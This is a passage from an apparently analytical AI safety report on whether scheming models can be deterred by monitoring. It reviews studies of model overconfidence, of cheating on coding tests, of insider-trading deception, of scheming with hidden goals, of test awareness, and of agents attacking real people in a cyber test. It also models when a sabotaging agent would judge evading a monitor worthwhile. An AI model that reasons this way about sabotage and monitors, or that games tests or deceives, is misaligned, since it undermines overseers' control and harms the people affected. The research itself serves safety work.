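Agent B discriminates perfectly but has the worst calibration error, and its Brier score is the same as that of Agent A, which doesn't discriminate at all. A developer who wants to know whether a model would be deterred should therefore check average overconfidence and AUROC separately, and also check how often the model's estimates exceed its action threshold.

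### Contracts that pay for success and charge for failure

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, they showed each model 1,140 short Python tasks, warned it that a later failure would have severe consequences, and asked for its chance of success. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Among Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and better at making this distinction, but the researchers found no such trend among Llama or GPT models.

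The second experiment penalized failure within the task itself. Each model played a software contractor who received nine offers in a row. If it accepted an offer, it had to write the code, and it earned $1 if the code worked and lost $1 if it didn't. Declining cost nothing. Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and mixed them so that half of all offers came from the solved group. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn a model an average of 50 cents per offer. The models could see their earlier offers, decisions and results, so they could learn from them.

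With these payoffs, the threshold formula implies that a model that cares only about average profit should accept any contract it has more than a 50% chance of completing. All the models initially overestimated their chances of success. By the ninth offer they still predicted success on more than half of the tasks, although they could complete only half. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 nevertheless accepted far fewer contracts as they gained experience, and their profits rose substantially. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its contracts, which is the right proportion. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 was larger than the Sonnet models but did worse than any of them.

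The models that improved did so mainly by declining more often, and became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. Their estimates fell much less than their acceptance rates. This can happen if a model's estimates cluster just above its threshold for accepting. For example, a model that accepts only when it estimates at least an 80% chance of success, and usually estimates 85%, will accept most offers. If its estimates fall by ten points, it will decline most of them. Similarly, a small rise in perceived odds could lead a deterred model to make many attempts.

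Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their own estimates. For each running total of profit or loss, they found the estimated chance of success that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds predicted nearly all of each model's decisions. Every model was averse to risk, meaning it would stake a dollar to win a dollar only at better than even odds. Most were less averse once they had lost more than $2. The models therefore acted roughly rationally on estimates that were too high, a combination that would make deterrence fail.

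Two features of the experiment weaken this result. The models had to state their odds and then their decision in the same line, so they may have chosen whatever fitted the number they had just written. The instructions also told them to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, so some of their apparent risk aversion may come from following instructions. But those instructions also make it more striking that several models kept accepting contracts they couldn't complete.

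In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer tasks, fixing faults in real software with up to 70 actions per task. After every action, Barkan and colleagues asked the model for a new estimate of its chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know each task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which improved their discrimination at first. Then their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they were failing too, and their discrimination fell below where it had started. Models that reasoned before each step did no better than those that didn't.

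### Predicted and actual success on 100 coding tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harder tasks. They chose 100 at random from a set in which the average solution changes 107 lines of code across four files. After a model finished a patch, a second copy of the same model read it, without being able to run tests, and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, but its average estimate was 73%. The figures were 22% and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 27% and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5.

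The models' errors leaned toward overconfidence. Across all the ways of asking, they gave 62% of the patches that failed at least a 70% chance of success, but gave only 11% of the patches that worked less than a 30% chance. Gemini's estimates hardly varied. Before any work had started, it gave the tasks an average chance of 99%, which left little room to rate one task as harder than another.

All three models told successes from failures slightly better when they had seen only the task and the existing code than when they had also seen the finished patch, although the differences could be due to chance. In one case, a model that had seen only the task gave it a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. After seeing a patch that looked sensible, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model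 from how hard the task is. The optimizer's curse could add to this, because an agent submits the patch that looks best to it, and a copy with the same blind spots will tend to overrate that patch too.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates when the work was a quarter, half and three quarters done. Claude's average fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which was below its actual success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. But confidence fell by about as much on the tasks the models went on to solve as on those they failed, so the drop was almost no help in predicting which tasks they would solve. In Barkan and colleagues' study, by contrast, Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. The two studies used different models, tasks and methods. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate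 copy look at it. Models may give lower estimates for unfinished work when another copy is doing it.

Some independent evidence suggests that models favour their own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when they had given it than when a user had. For one group of wrong answers, they put the chance of being right at almost zero when the user gave the answer, but at up to 60% when they gave it themselves. Kaddour and colleagues got a mixed result for code. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. All the models were overconfident regardless of who had written the patch, so favouritism can't fully explain their overconfidence.

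### Asking a model to look for faults

In another version of the experiment, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copy to look for bugs, overlooked cases and gaps before estimating the chance that the patch was correct. This reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. The share of failed patches that the copy rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%.

One failed patch was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer judged it a small, sensible addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for faults gave it 25%, because it noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the output.

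That reviewer had found a real fault, but the instruction can also make a model lower its estimates for all patches, including good ones. Kaddour and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing how far the estimates fell for good and bad patches.

| Model | Average fall for patches that worked | Average fall for patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
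| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

With the instruction, GPT became more pessimistic about good and bad patches alike. Anyone who knew its past success rate could have improved its calibration without the instruction by adjusting its original estimates. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for the bad patches, so the instruction seems to have helped them distinguish bad patches from good ones. With only 100 tasks, though, these differences could be due to chance.

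A developer could use this instruction to get better estimates from a model that wants to help, but a scheming model might not look for faults in its own plan before acting. If it did, it might give up some hopeless attempts, but it might also repair a weakness in the plan and try anyway. The experiment can't distinguish these effects because the reviewer could only rate the patch, not change it.

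### What gaps of this size would mean at a 60% threshold

The scheming agent at the online shop had a threshold of 60%. If it judged its sabotage attempts as these three models judged their patches, it would put its odds of success at 73%, 77% or 61% on average, all above the threshold. Its true odds would be 35%, 22% or 27%, so a calibrated agent would hold back in every case.

In the earlier examples, the agent's true odds were 20% and its estimates varied with a standard deviation of 15 points. Adding each model's average overconfidence to those odds lets us calculate how often the agent would act. An unbiased agent would act on 0.4% of opportunities.

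| Model whose gap the agent has | Gap, ordinary review | Agent acts on | Gap, looking for faults | Agent acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 38 points | 45% | 26 points | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 points | 84% | 40 points | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34 points | 34% | 20 points | 9% |

These figures are illustrative, not predictions of what any of these models would do. The threshold and the spread of errors are invented, and nobody has shown that a model would misjudge sabotage by the same amount as an ordinary repair. But if the errors did carry over to sabotage, the figures show how much margin a deterrence argument would need. Looking for faults would cut the number of attempts considerably, but even the best result in the table is one attempt in every eleven opportunities.

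### Whether more capable models judge themselves better

Whether models are overconfident depends on the task. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questions from six sets, having published their analysis plan in advance. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers and got 79% right, a much smaller gap than on the coding tasks. They were overconfident about hard logic puzzles but underconfident about easier science and reading questions.

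In one set of questions, the researchers varied only the difficulty. They told a model a person's sex and current age, then asked it to guess the person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within one, five, ten or twenty years. Official life tables gave the true probabilities. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the true probability was about 10%. Over all four ranges, five models that reason before they answer were very close to calibrated, with average confidence of 53.5% against a true 54.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 was underconfident by about four points. Six models that answer without reasoning first were overconfident by about 14 points.

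Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and find it in people too. It arises whenever confidence changes too little with difficulty. If a model's confidence stays near 80% whatever the task, it will be overconfident about tasks it solves 40% of the time and underconfident about tasks it solves 95% of the time. This weakens deterrence because getting past a good monitor is hard. The further a developer lowers the true odds of success, the more such a model will overestimate them.

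The effect also makes it hard to tell whether more capable models predict their own success better. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their odds of success before attempting command-line tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. GLM-5.2, a large model, was overconfident by 13 points on an easier set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Two models small enough to run on a consumer device were more overconfident. Tmax-9B overestimated its odds by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 88% chance of success but failed all 32 attempts.

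On the easier set, the models' average predictions (each model's success rate plus its gap) are quite similar, which weakens the apparent evidence that self-assessment improves with capability.

| Model | Actual success | Gap | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | about 86% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | about 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | about 80% |

The large model was less overconfident mainly because it succeeded more often. Its optimism would do little harm on ordinary work, where success becomes more common as models improve. But if monitors improve along with the models, success against them might stay rare, and the same optimism would again be a large error.

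*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 kinds of task, from chess problems to moral judgements. On standard tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank as models got larger, but on hard tasks it stayed large even for the biggest models. Models' ratings of how much effort a task took predicted failure better than their stated confidence did, and were less optimistic. Developers might therefore learn more about a model's perceived odds by asking indirectly.

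*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested the newest models in these studies. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, controlled a simulated person doing household tasks, while the simulator occasionally made an action fail or undid earlier work. Before starting, the models generally expected near-complete success. Their forecasts became lower and more accurate as they worked, but even after finishing, the models still overestimated what they had achieved. Seven times out of eight, a model repeated its previous forecast, and about nine in ten of those repeated forecasts predicted complete success.

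In both families, the model with the higher-tier name did worse at the tasks and at judging its own progress, with Sol behind Terra and Sonnet behind Haiku. All eight models' confidence gave some indication of which of their judgements were right. Yang and colleagues tested none of Anthropic's larger Opus models and only a Flash model from Google, so the largest models from those two companies may judge themselves better. So far, the evidence suggests that newer models are often less overconfident on tasks they find easy, but it doesn't show that greater capability alone fixes overconfidence on hard ones. Developers may be able to train overconfidence away, as Hathidara (2026) partly did for an agent in a text-based household game in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*

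### Whether models act on the odds they state

All these figures come from asking models how likely they are to succeed. They matter for deterrence only if a model's stated odds match the odds its choices imply, and studies disagree about how closely the two match.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models could either answer an exam question or abstain. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points depending on the penalty set, and abstaining scored zero. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100 it should be at least 99% confident. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. On a very difficult exam, GPT-5-nano estimated on average that its answers had a 51% chance of being right, but under high penalties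 only 19% of its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

This seems to conflict with the contracts experiment, where models turned down work. One possible explanation is that models answer questions out of habit, because training rewards answering and rarely rewards leaving a question blank. The contract prompt, by contrast, presented declining as a normal business decision and urged caution. If so, a model's choice depends on its default behavior as well as its estimated odds of success. For sabotage, the default is probably to hold back, because developers train models not to cause harm. A model with that habit might hold back even when it thought its odds were good, but the added safety would then come from the habit rather than from deterrence.

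Newer models seem to connect their estimates to their choices more closely. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 related questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. If a model has a consistent belief about a case, a single number should predict all its answers. This was largely true of the most capable models, whose stated probability alone captured more than 90% of what could be predicted from all their other answers together. GPT-5.6 Terra also came closest to the decision thresholds it was given. Weaker models' decisions changed with the wording, and they often required better odds when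 the same choice was described as a bet.

Smolin and Wilder also found that two copies of a model can form different beliefs about the same case. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, and asked for several estimates each time. About half of the variation between estimates for the same case came from differences in the reasoning. So an estimate from a separate conversation is an imperfect guide to what a copy believes when it is deciding whether to act. The finding is also direct evidence that copies don't share all their errors, and when a model has many opportunities, these differences make at least one attempt more likely.

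*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Google DeepMind that directly changed a model's internal confidence. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguished Gemma 3 27B's confident answers from its unsure ones, then strengthened or weakened that pattern while the model decided whether to answer a question. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when the pattern was weakened most and 7% when it was strengthened most, so confidence of some kind helps cause the decision. The confidence that models stated only partly reflected this internal signal. It helped predict when they would abstain, but it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers.

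In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2026) studied models' choices instead of asking how confident they were. Models aimed to get as many questions right as possible, and could either answer each one themselves or pass it to a simulated teammate whose ability they had seen. They tended to pass along the questions they would have got wrong, and newer models did so more reliably. However, the effect was modest, and models relied heavily on whether a question looked difficult.

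The models in these experiments had no obvious reason to lie about their confidence, but a scheming model would have one. If it thought it could get past the monitor, it might claim that its odds were poor so that its developer wouldn't improve the monitor. Choices like those in Ackerman's game are harder to fake than a stated number, but a model that recognised the game's purpose could fake them too.

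### The estimate that nobody has measured

A model has a lot of evidence for estimating whether it can fix a bug. During training it probably attempted many thousands of similar tasks and received automatic test results for each attempt. In the contracts experiment, models learned their results within moments, but several still failed to correct their estimates.

An agent that hides a weakness in a patch gets much less feedback. If the overnight monitor raises no alert, the agent may have escaped detection, but staff may also be investigating quietly, or they might find the weakness months later, when that copy of the agent no longer exists. An agent could easily take the lack of an alert as a sign that it succeeded. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a model had to eat a piece of bread, but the simulator made it drop the bread. The model noticed its empty hand and concluded that it had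 finished eating, although the bread was in plain view on the floor.

The odds that sabotage succeeds depend on the monitor as well as the agent's skill. Suppose a hidden weakness works as intended two times out of three, and the monitor misses 30% of the weaknesses the agent hides. The true odds of success are then 20%. If the agent thinks its weaknesses always work but is right about the monitor, it puts its odds at only 30%, half of its 60% threshold for acting. Overconfidence about its code therefore can't make it act unless it also believes that the monitor misses at least 60% of the weaknesses it hides.

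The experiments on coding tasks don't measure that second belief, which matters most in this example. Barkan and colleagues propose, as future work, asking models for their odds on tasks in which they try to get code past a monitor. The hard-easy effect suggests that models would overestimate their chances against a strong monitor. But a model that has read a lot about AI control, or that suspects every tempting opportunity is a test, might underestimate them.

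## Whether models respond to the risk of being caught

Premise 1 of the deterrence argument is that the model weighs the consequences before it acts. This can be false even if the model judges its odds of success perfectly. Researchers test the premise by telling models about monitoring, fines or sanctions and counting how often they break a rule. Some models then break it less often, some just as often, and a few more often.

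### What a good test has to vary

A test should vary the stated chance of detection and the penalty separately, because deterrence predicts how far a harsher penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection. For example, the coding agent at the online shop values success at 100, getting caught at 0 and holding back at 60, so it should act only if it believes the chance of detection is below 40%. It should therefore act if it learns that the monitors catch 30% of attempts and hold back if they catch 50%. If a harsher penalty lowers the value of getting caught to −100, the threshold falls to 20%, and the agent should hold back in both cases. An agent that held back whenever anyone mentioned monitoring, regardless of the chance of detection or the penalty, would not be weighing the risk.

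Researchers also need a comparison in which they remind the model of the rule without mentioning monitoring. Mentioning a reviewer suggests that somebody cares about the rule, so a model might behave better without considering its chances of getting caught. Researchers also need to know whether the model believes the situation is real. A model that thinks it is in a test may expect no real penalty, or it may expect the testers to review everything it does.

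In a 2023 experiment, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure from its manager to perform. GPT-4 made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasons from the manager. The researchers also varied the risk of being caught. Even strong prohibitions did not end the deception, though they made it rarer, as Okamoto, Erol and Erol note in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026). But the experiment tested only one model, now several generations old, in one scenario, and later experiments show that models differ a great deal.

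### A fine that weakened a rule

Okamoto and colleagues had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant in a company's chat workspace. A regulation covered purchases above $1,000 and favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. For a toner order, the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200. The cheapest uncertified one delivered faster and charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. The researchers described four levels of enforcement.

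| Level | Stated chance of an audit | Fine | Chance of a fine at which breaking the rule stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not mentioned | none | never |
| Small | unlikely | $2,400 | 100% |
| Medium | possible | $4,800 | 50% |
| Large | likely | $7,200 | 33% |

When the rule was a plain command that didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models always obeyed it. Adding the small, unlikely fine cut compliance from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4 31B. Five models still complied every time. Compliance in the other five fell by 4 to 21 points, which could be chance, since each figure comes from at most 25 attempts.

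Gemini returned to full compliance when the fine was large and likely. It broke the rule only when that was cheaper than obeying, as a deterrable agent should. Of the models tested, Gemini responded most clearly to enforcement, but weak enforcement also worsened its compliance the most.

One explanation is that a stated fine makes breaking a rule seem like something one can pay to do. Okamoto and colleagues compare their result to a study of daycare centres by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for it. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of being late. Similarly, a model that refuses to break a rule whatever it might gain has no action threshold, and a stated fine may give it one.

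The sentence that mentioned the fine also described detection as unlikely, so a model that had assumed strict enforcement would have had reason to lower its estimate of the risk, even if it never treated the fine as a price. The experiment can't separate the effect of this information from the effect of pricing the violation, because audits became more likely as the fines grew. For the same reason, it can't show whether the models responded more to the chance of a fine or to its size. Under either explanation, a developer who mentions that monitoring is patchy could weaken a refusal that hadn't depended on monitoring.

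The wording of the rule mattered too. The small fine did not change Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance when the rule was a command, but cut it from 60% to 8% when the prompt merely stated that the regulation existed. News that another company had paid a fine then raised Grok's compliance to 92%, and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. The example of enforcement seems to have made these models treat the risk as real, or the rule as serious.

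These models were not scheming. The company would have paid the fine, and the prompt told the models to keep costs down, so they were weighing their employer's losses rather than their own. They also made little attempt to hide what they did, and mentioned the regulation in their stated reasoning in 96% of the violations.

### Telling a model that someone will check

Cheating on programming tasks is closer to the coding agent's situation. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a set of 60 tasks, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Sonnet cheated by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case. Ghosh then repeated the tasks with one sentence added to the instructions.

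| Content of the added sentence | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| No added sentence | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

The last sentence worked best even though it mentions no observer. The other three might therefore have worked only by reminding Sonnet of the rule, and Ghosh accepts that the data can't separate the effect of such a reminder from that of an expectation of getting caught. The results also don't show how Sonnet would respond to a higher or lower chance of detection, since none of the sentences stated one.

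In a follow-up, Ghosh offered Sonnet an extra tool for running commands and falsely described it as unrecorded. If being recorded had deterred Sonnet from cheating, it might have used this tool to cheat. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 without the tool, and never used the tool to write a cheat. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because the special case would still have been visible in the program Sonnet submitted, so a model that feared detection would have gained little by writing it in private.

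In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) compared seven models on similar tasks. In half the attempts, they told the model that a human auditor would review every change to its files.

| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
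| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The notice had a clear effect only on Kimi and GPT-5.6. In Ozer and Nti's planned analysis, which pooled the first five models they tested, the effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They added Kimi and Gemini later and found the differences between models only in exploratory analysis, so the pattern needs to be replicated.

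Much of the cheating may also have come from confusion about what the user wanted. The task required the program to pass every test and follow its specification, but it could not do both. When Ozer and Nti told the models to prioritize the specification and report the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Differences in the instructions may also explain why Sonnet never cheated here but often did in Ghosh's experiment. A model that breaks a rule because it misreads its instructions needs better instructions, and its response to an auditor is weak evidence of how a scheming model would respond.

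The reasons models give for refusing are also a poor guide to whether the risk of being caught deters them. In an earlier part of the study, Ozer and Nti asked models to imagine having human impulses and to choose between an honest option and a shortcut. GPT-5.6 gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals and never relied on fear of getting caught. DeepSeek relied mainly on that fear in 17 refusals, and Qwen in 36. Yet of these three models, only GPT-5.6 responded to the auditor on the programming tasks.

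Some models consider detection before they act. In 35% of the attempts in which a model cheated, it reasoned about whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. The figure was highest for Kimi, at 72%, and Kimi also responded most to the notice. But Kimi clearly explained the conflict to the user in 70 of the 83 attempts in which it cheated, so it was not behaving like a model trying to avoid detection.

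Awareness of monitoring can even coincide with more misconduct. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave five older models a hidden long-term goal and a hint to pursue it, in 400 workplace scenarios. In some prompts, they also told the model that a monitor could see its actions but not its reasoning.

| Model | Schemed, no monitoring mentioned | Schemed, actions monitored |
|---|---|---|
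| o4-mini | 77% | 82% |
| o1 | 71% | 76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 69% |

Two Qwen models schemed almost every time in both conditions. Telling models that the monitor could also see their reasoning made little difference compared with not mentioning monitoring. Ruan and colleagues suggest that mentioning a monitor may make the conflict more obvious to the model and lead it to plan more deliberately.

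The increases may be a result of the scoring, which counted reasoning about how to avoid detection as one sign of scheming. A model has more reason to discuss detection when its prompt mentions a monitor. Each of the three increases is also small enough that it could be chance, though all the changes were in the same direction. The experiment doesn't show that monitoring generally provokes misconduct, but it also doesn't support the idea that announcing monitoring is enough to stop a model that already has a conflicting goal.

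### Sanctions and spelled-out payoffs

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town in which offenders were actually punished, whereas the notices above only described what might happen. Ten agents, all running on the same Grok model, could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. Agents gained influence by committing crimes. A victim or witness could report a crime from anywhere, and if the report was proven, the offender lost influence.

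Over ten runs, one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 86% of the crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile included instructions to create conflict, including through physical confrontations, and in its reasoning, it treated being reported as more conflict. Such an agent may prefer getting caught to holding back, in which case no odds of being caught would deter it.

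Agents could also expect to gain more from crime than they would lose to sanctions. By the researchers' rough estimate, an agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so even if every report led to a sanction, the expected loss was only 0.33 × 210 ≈ 69 points. Agents would have had to report more than 38% of cases for the expected loss to exceed the gain. An agent that calculated correctly would have kept offending, so Anchor's persistence doesn't show that sanctions can't work on models.

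The other nine agents may have responded to the risk. They committed 28 crimes in five runs where proof depended on witnesses, and 11 in five runs where a signed record could prove any crime. The prompts also told the agents how certain proof was, so the difference may have come from the description rather than the sanctions. With so few runs, it could also be due to chance. The researchers helped design the record system they were testing, so they had an interest in the result. However, they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

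Prevention worked regardless of Anchor's goals. In five earlier runs, software blocked all 37 attempted crimes, 36 of them by Anchor, before they took effect.

Threats may also stop working if no one carries them out. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face even though they believed someone would scrutinise their transcripts. The paper argues that agents who see others attack for days without consequences would lower their estimate of the risk, so detection has to be real and visible some of the time to deter them. This prediction comes from a mathematical argument, but it fits the rise in compliance when the purchasing assistants heard about another company's fine.

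An agent can respond to incentives only if it works out what they are. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answers. An auditor then checked some of the reports by changing one part at a time and seeing whether the answer changed. Under one rule, the auditor mostly checked the parts the model called important, so a model could avoid scrutiny by reporting that no part had mattered.

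Suppose changing one part of the question would alter the answer half the time, and the auditor tries three changes. A truthful model reports 50%, but three trials can't give exactly 50%, so its average squared error is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.08. A model that reports zero for every part is never checked, so it is not penalized. Under a second rule, the auditor chose what to check without looking at the report, so honest reporting scored best.

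When Zhang and colleagues listed the expected payoff of each possible report, the models almost always chose the one with the highest payoff, hiding influences under the first rule and telling the truth under the second. When the researchers described the rules but left out the payoffs, the models adapted much less. In repeated games with feedback, the models moved in the predicted direction, but only weakly, and most clearly in the two strongest models. The models can therefore follow an incentive when the payoffs are listed, but a scheming model won't be given a list of its payoffs from sabotage.

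Models may instead respond to the general kind of situation they are in. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had older Qwen 2.5 models play a game in which each player could keep tokens or put them in a shared pot. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known last round. But they didn't stop cooperating in the last round, when they had nothing left to gain by it. Such a model might respond to the mention of monitoring but ignore whether the monitor caught 20% or 80% of attempts. Teo also cites a study of 25 models that did stop cooperating in the last round, so not all models have this weakness.

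### When a model thinks it is being tested

All of these experiments were tests, and models sometimes realise that. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, in about 29% of transcripts Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it was being tested. Researchers may therefore wrongly conclude that a stated risk deterred a model that behaved well because it suspected a test, or that a model ignores risk when it didn't believe the penalty was real.

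Models respond differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that suppressed internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave when offered a tempting opportunity. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that the effects vary in size and direction between models. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for cheating, found that agents still cheated when they suspected a test of their honesty.

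An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell what a model believes. During a cybersecurity test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent reasoned that its setting was probably real, yet treated the developers it targeted as part of the test. Constellation Research quotes AISI's early view that the evidence on what the agent believed was "a mixed picture".

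AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. So unless the model didn't believe what it was told, it can't have attacked only because it mistook reality for a test. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They could have attacked less because of better training, greater suspicion that they were being tested, or both.

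A model's beliefs about testing may also depend on what it is already inclined to do. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. Such a model might decide that a situation is only a test partly because that would make the action it is considering acceptable. Better evidence that the situation was real might then not change what it did.

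### How far current models are deterrable

Criminologists face a similar problem with people. Ozer and Nti note research finding that the certainty of getting caught deters offenders more than the severity of the punishment. But offenders act on the risk they perceive, which often differs from the actual risk of arrest. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite figures from New South Wales showing that legal action begins within 90 days for about 30% of non-domestic assaults and 21% of thefts from a person. Few thieves are likely to know these figures, and one who has got away with several thefts may think the risk is lower than it is.

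When researchers tell a model its risk of being caught, through a number or a warning, they can test how it responds to that risk but not how well it would estimate the risk itself. A scheming model would have to estimate it from scattered evidence about its monitors and its own skill, and models often overrate their skill.

The experiments show that some current models can be deterred in a limited sense. These models change their behaviour when someone mentions enforcement, and they follow incentives closely when the payoffs are explicit. Other models ignore the same warnings, and the response can reverse when the stated penalty is weak. A developer would therefore have to test premise 1 separately for each model, and probably again after retraining it.

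Even then, the penalties in these tests mostly fell on a company, a test score or a character in a game, whereas premise 3 concerns a setback to the model's own goals, such as retraining. Ozer and Nti came closest to testing this by threatening to shut models down. Three models that often cheated did so about as often with the threat as without it. But the threat was pressure to finish the task, not a punishment for cheating, so the result doesn't show whether the risk of being shut down would deter a model with goals of its own from making an attempt.

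## Whether overconfidence makes a misaligned model more or less dangerous

Overconfidence makes a scheming model harder to deter, but it also makes the model more likely to act early, badly and visibly. A calibrated model is easier to deter today, but it may wait until its true odds are good, which would leave its developer with no warning. Which is more dangerous depends mainly on whether the model has good opportunities to succeed and on what the developer does after the first failed attempt.

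### Two agents with the same threshold

Suppose the coding agent at the online shop has its usual threshold of 60% and will get 1,000 opportunities. The true odds of success are 1% for 995 of them and 70% for the other five, perhaps because a monitor is down for maintenance. A calibrated agent passes up the 1% opportunities and waits for a 70% one. Its first attempt therefore has a 70% chance of success, with no earlier misbehavior on its record.

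A second agent adds 60 points to every estimate. It puts a 1% chance at 61%, so it acts on the first opportunity it meets. That opportunity is almost certainly a bad one, on which the agent gets caught 99 times in 100. If staff then withdraw it for good, the shop has escaped harm. But if they put it back to work uncorrected and it makes 100 such attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. By the 120th attempt it is 70%, the same as for the calibrated agent.

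The calibrated agent is safer if no good opportunity ever comes up, because it then never acts. Suppose staff always withdraw an agent after one failure and failed attempts do no harm. The overconfident agent then succeeds about 1% of the time, and the calibrated agent is safer only if its chance of ever meeting a 70% opportunity is below about 1.4%. A developer would have to be very sure of its monitors to prefer the calibrated agent under these assumptions.

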